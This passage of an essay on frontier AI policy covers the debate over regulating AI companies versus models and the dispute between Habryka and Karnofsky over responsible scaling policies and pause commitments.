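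### Models, companies or uses

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan raised a different objection in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most frontier rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply them to the large companies that develop such models, which a regulator could identify by, for example, their annual spending on AI research and development.

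The case for regulating the company as a whole has grown stronger as training compute has become a poorer guide to a model's abilities. Much of the danger also depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how well it guards its model weights, what it lets models do internally and whether it listens to worried staff. Rules about released models or customers' uses fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly because it happened during testing. A duty on the company to monitor its models wherever they run would at least have applied.

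A spending threshold exempts small developers even when their models are dangerous, and cheap copies of last year's best model are likely to come from them. A legislature can reduce this problem by keeping a second test based on the model itself, as California's law already does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's disagreement with the proposals of 2023 is also fairly narrow, and is mostly about how to decide which developers to cover. Those proposals used the model to decide this, but they already placed many of the duties, such as protecting weights and reporting incidents, on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would look wrong about coverage if the first severe harm came from a developer too small for their rules to cover.

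### Promises instead of a slowdown

The harshest criticism came from people who feared extinction as much as anyone. In a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, commented that the strategy behind such promises had been a huge waste of resources.

By Habryka's account, people worried about AI had a choice in 2023. They could tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for measures to slow it, such as limits on the compute a company could use for training. Or they could ask for conditional commitments, under which a developer would stop if tests revealed a certain danger. Sceptics could agree to the conditional plan because it would require nothing of them if the danger never came. Habryka guessed that about 60% of the field's talent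 and funding went to plans of this kind. The plan needed tests clear enough to trigger a promise and promises firm enough to hold, and he thought it had ended up with neither: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens."

He is largely right about both. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had passed some of its thresholds, and it withdrew its promise to pause without ever having paused under it. But he went too far in claiming that no company had made conditional commitments. Anthropic had, and it acted on one in May 2025, when it put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the model might have reached a threshold, though this was a much smaller step than a pause.

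Karnofsky answered that political will for any kind of slowdown had fallen well short of his hopes, and that this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been much worse than a later one, because researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable models and the models of 2023 posed almost no catastrophic risk. Habryka replied that he had never expected a sudden pause. He meant measures that add friction straight away, such as the liability in SB 1047 or a moratorium on new data centres, and he wanted people to talk to policymakers plainly about extinction. SB 1047 had failed by then, so Habryka was comparing a strategy that had produced disappointing results with his own, which had produced hardly any.

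Supporters of the company policies had also made a more modest prediction. *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier EA Forum post, called voluntary action insufficient but predicted that the policies would make effective regulation easier. This prediction has held up better than the companies' promises, since the policies influenced later rules in California and the EU.

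Habryka's point about wasted talent is harder to assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, replied that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed 14 people at METR, including Barnes, with earlier ties to the field, and Barnes agreed that her first wording had overstated the case. But people who are good at testing models may not be good at lobbying for a moratorium, so closing METR in 2023 might not have produced many campaigners.

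Habryka's verdict would be less convincing if a developer stopped work on a model because a test result crossed a threshold the developer had published in advance, or if a legislature wrote such a threshold into law. The emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act come close, but they would depend on an official's judgement rather than a test result. Supporters of a direct slowdown now have their own bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If it attracts no more support than the pause letter did, even after the break-ins of 2026, the attention given to evaluations probably did not prevent a slowdown.
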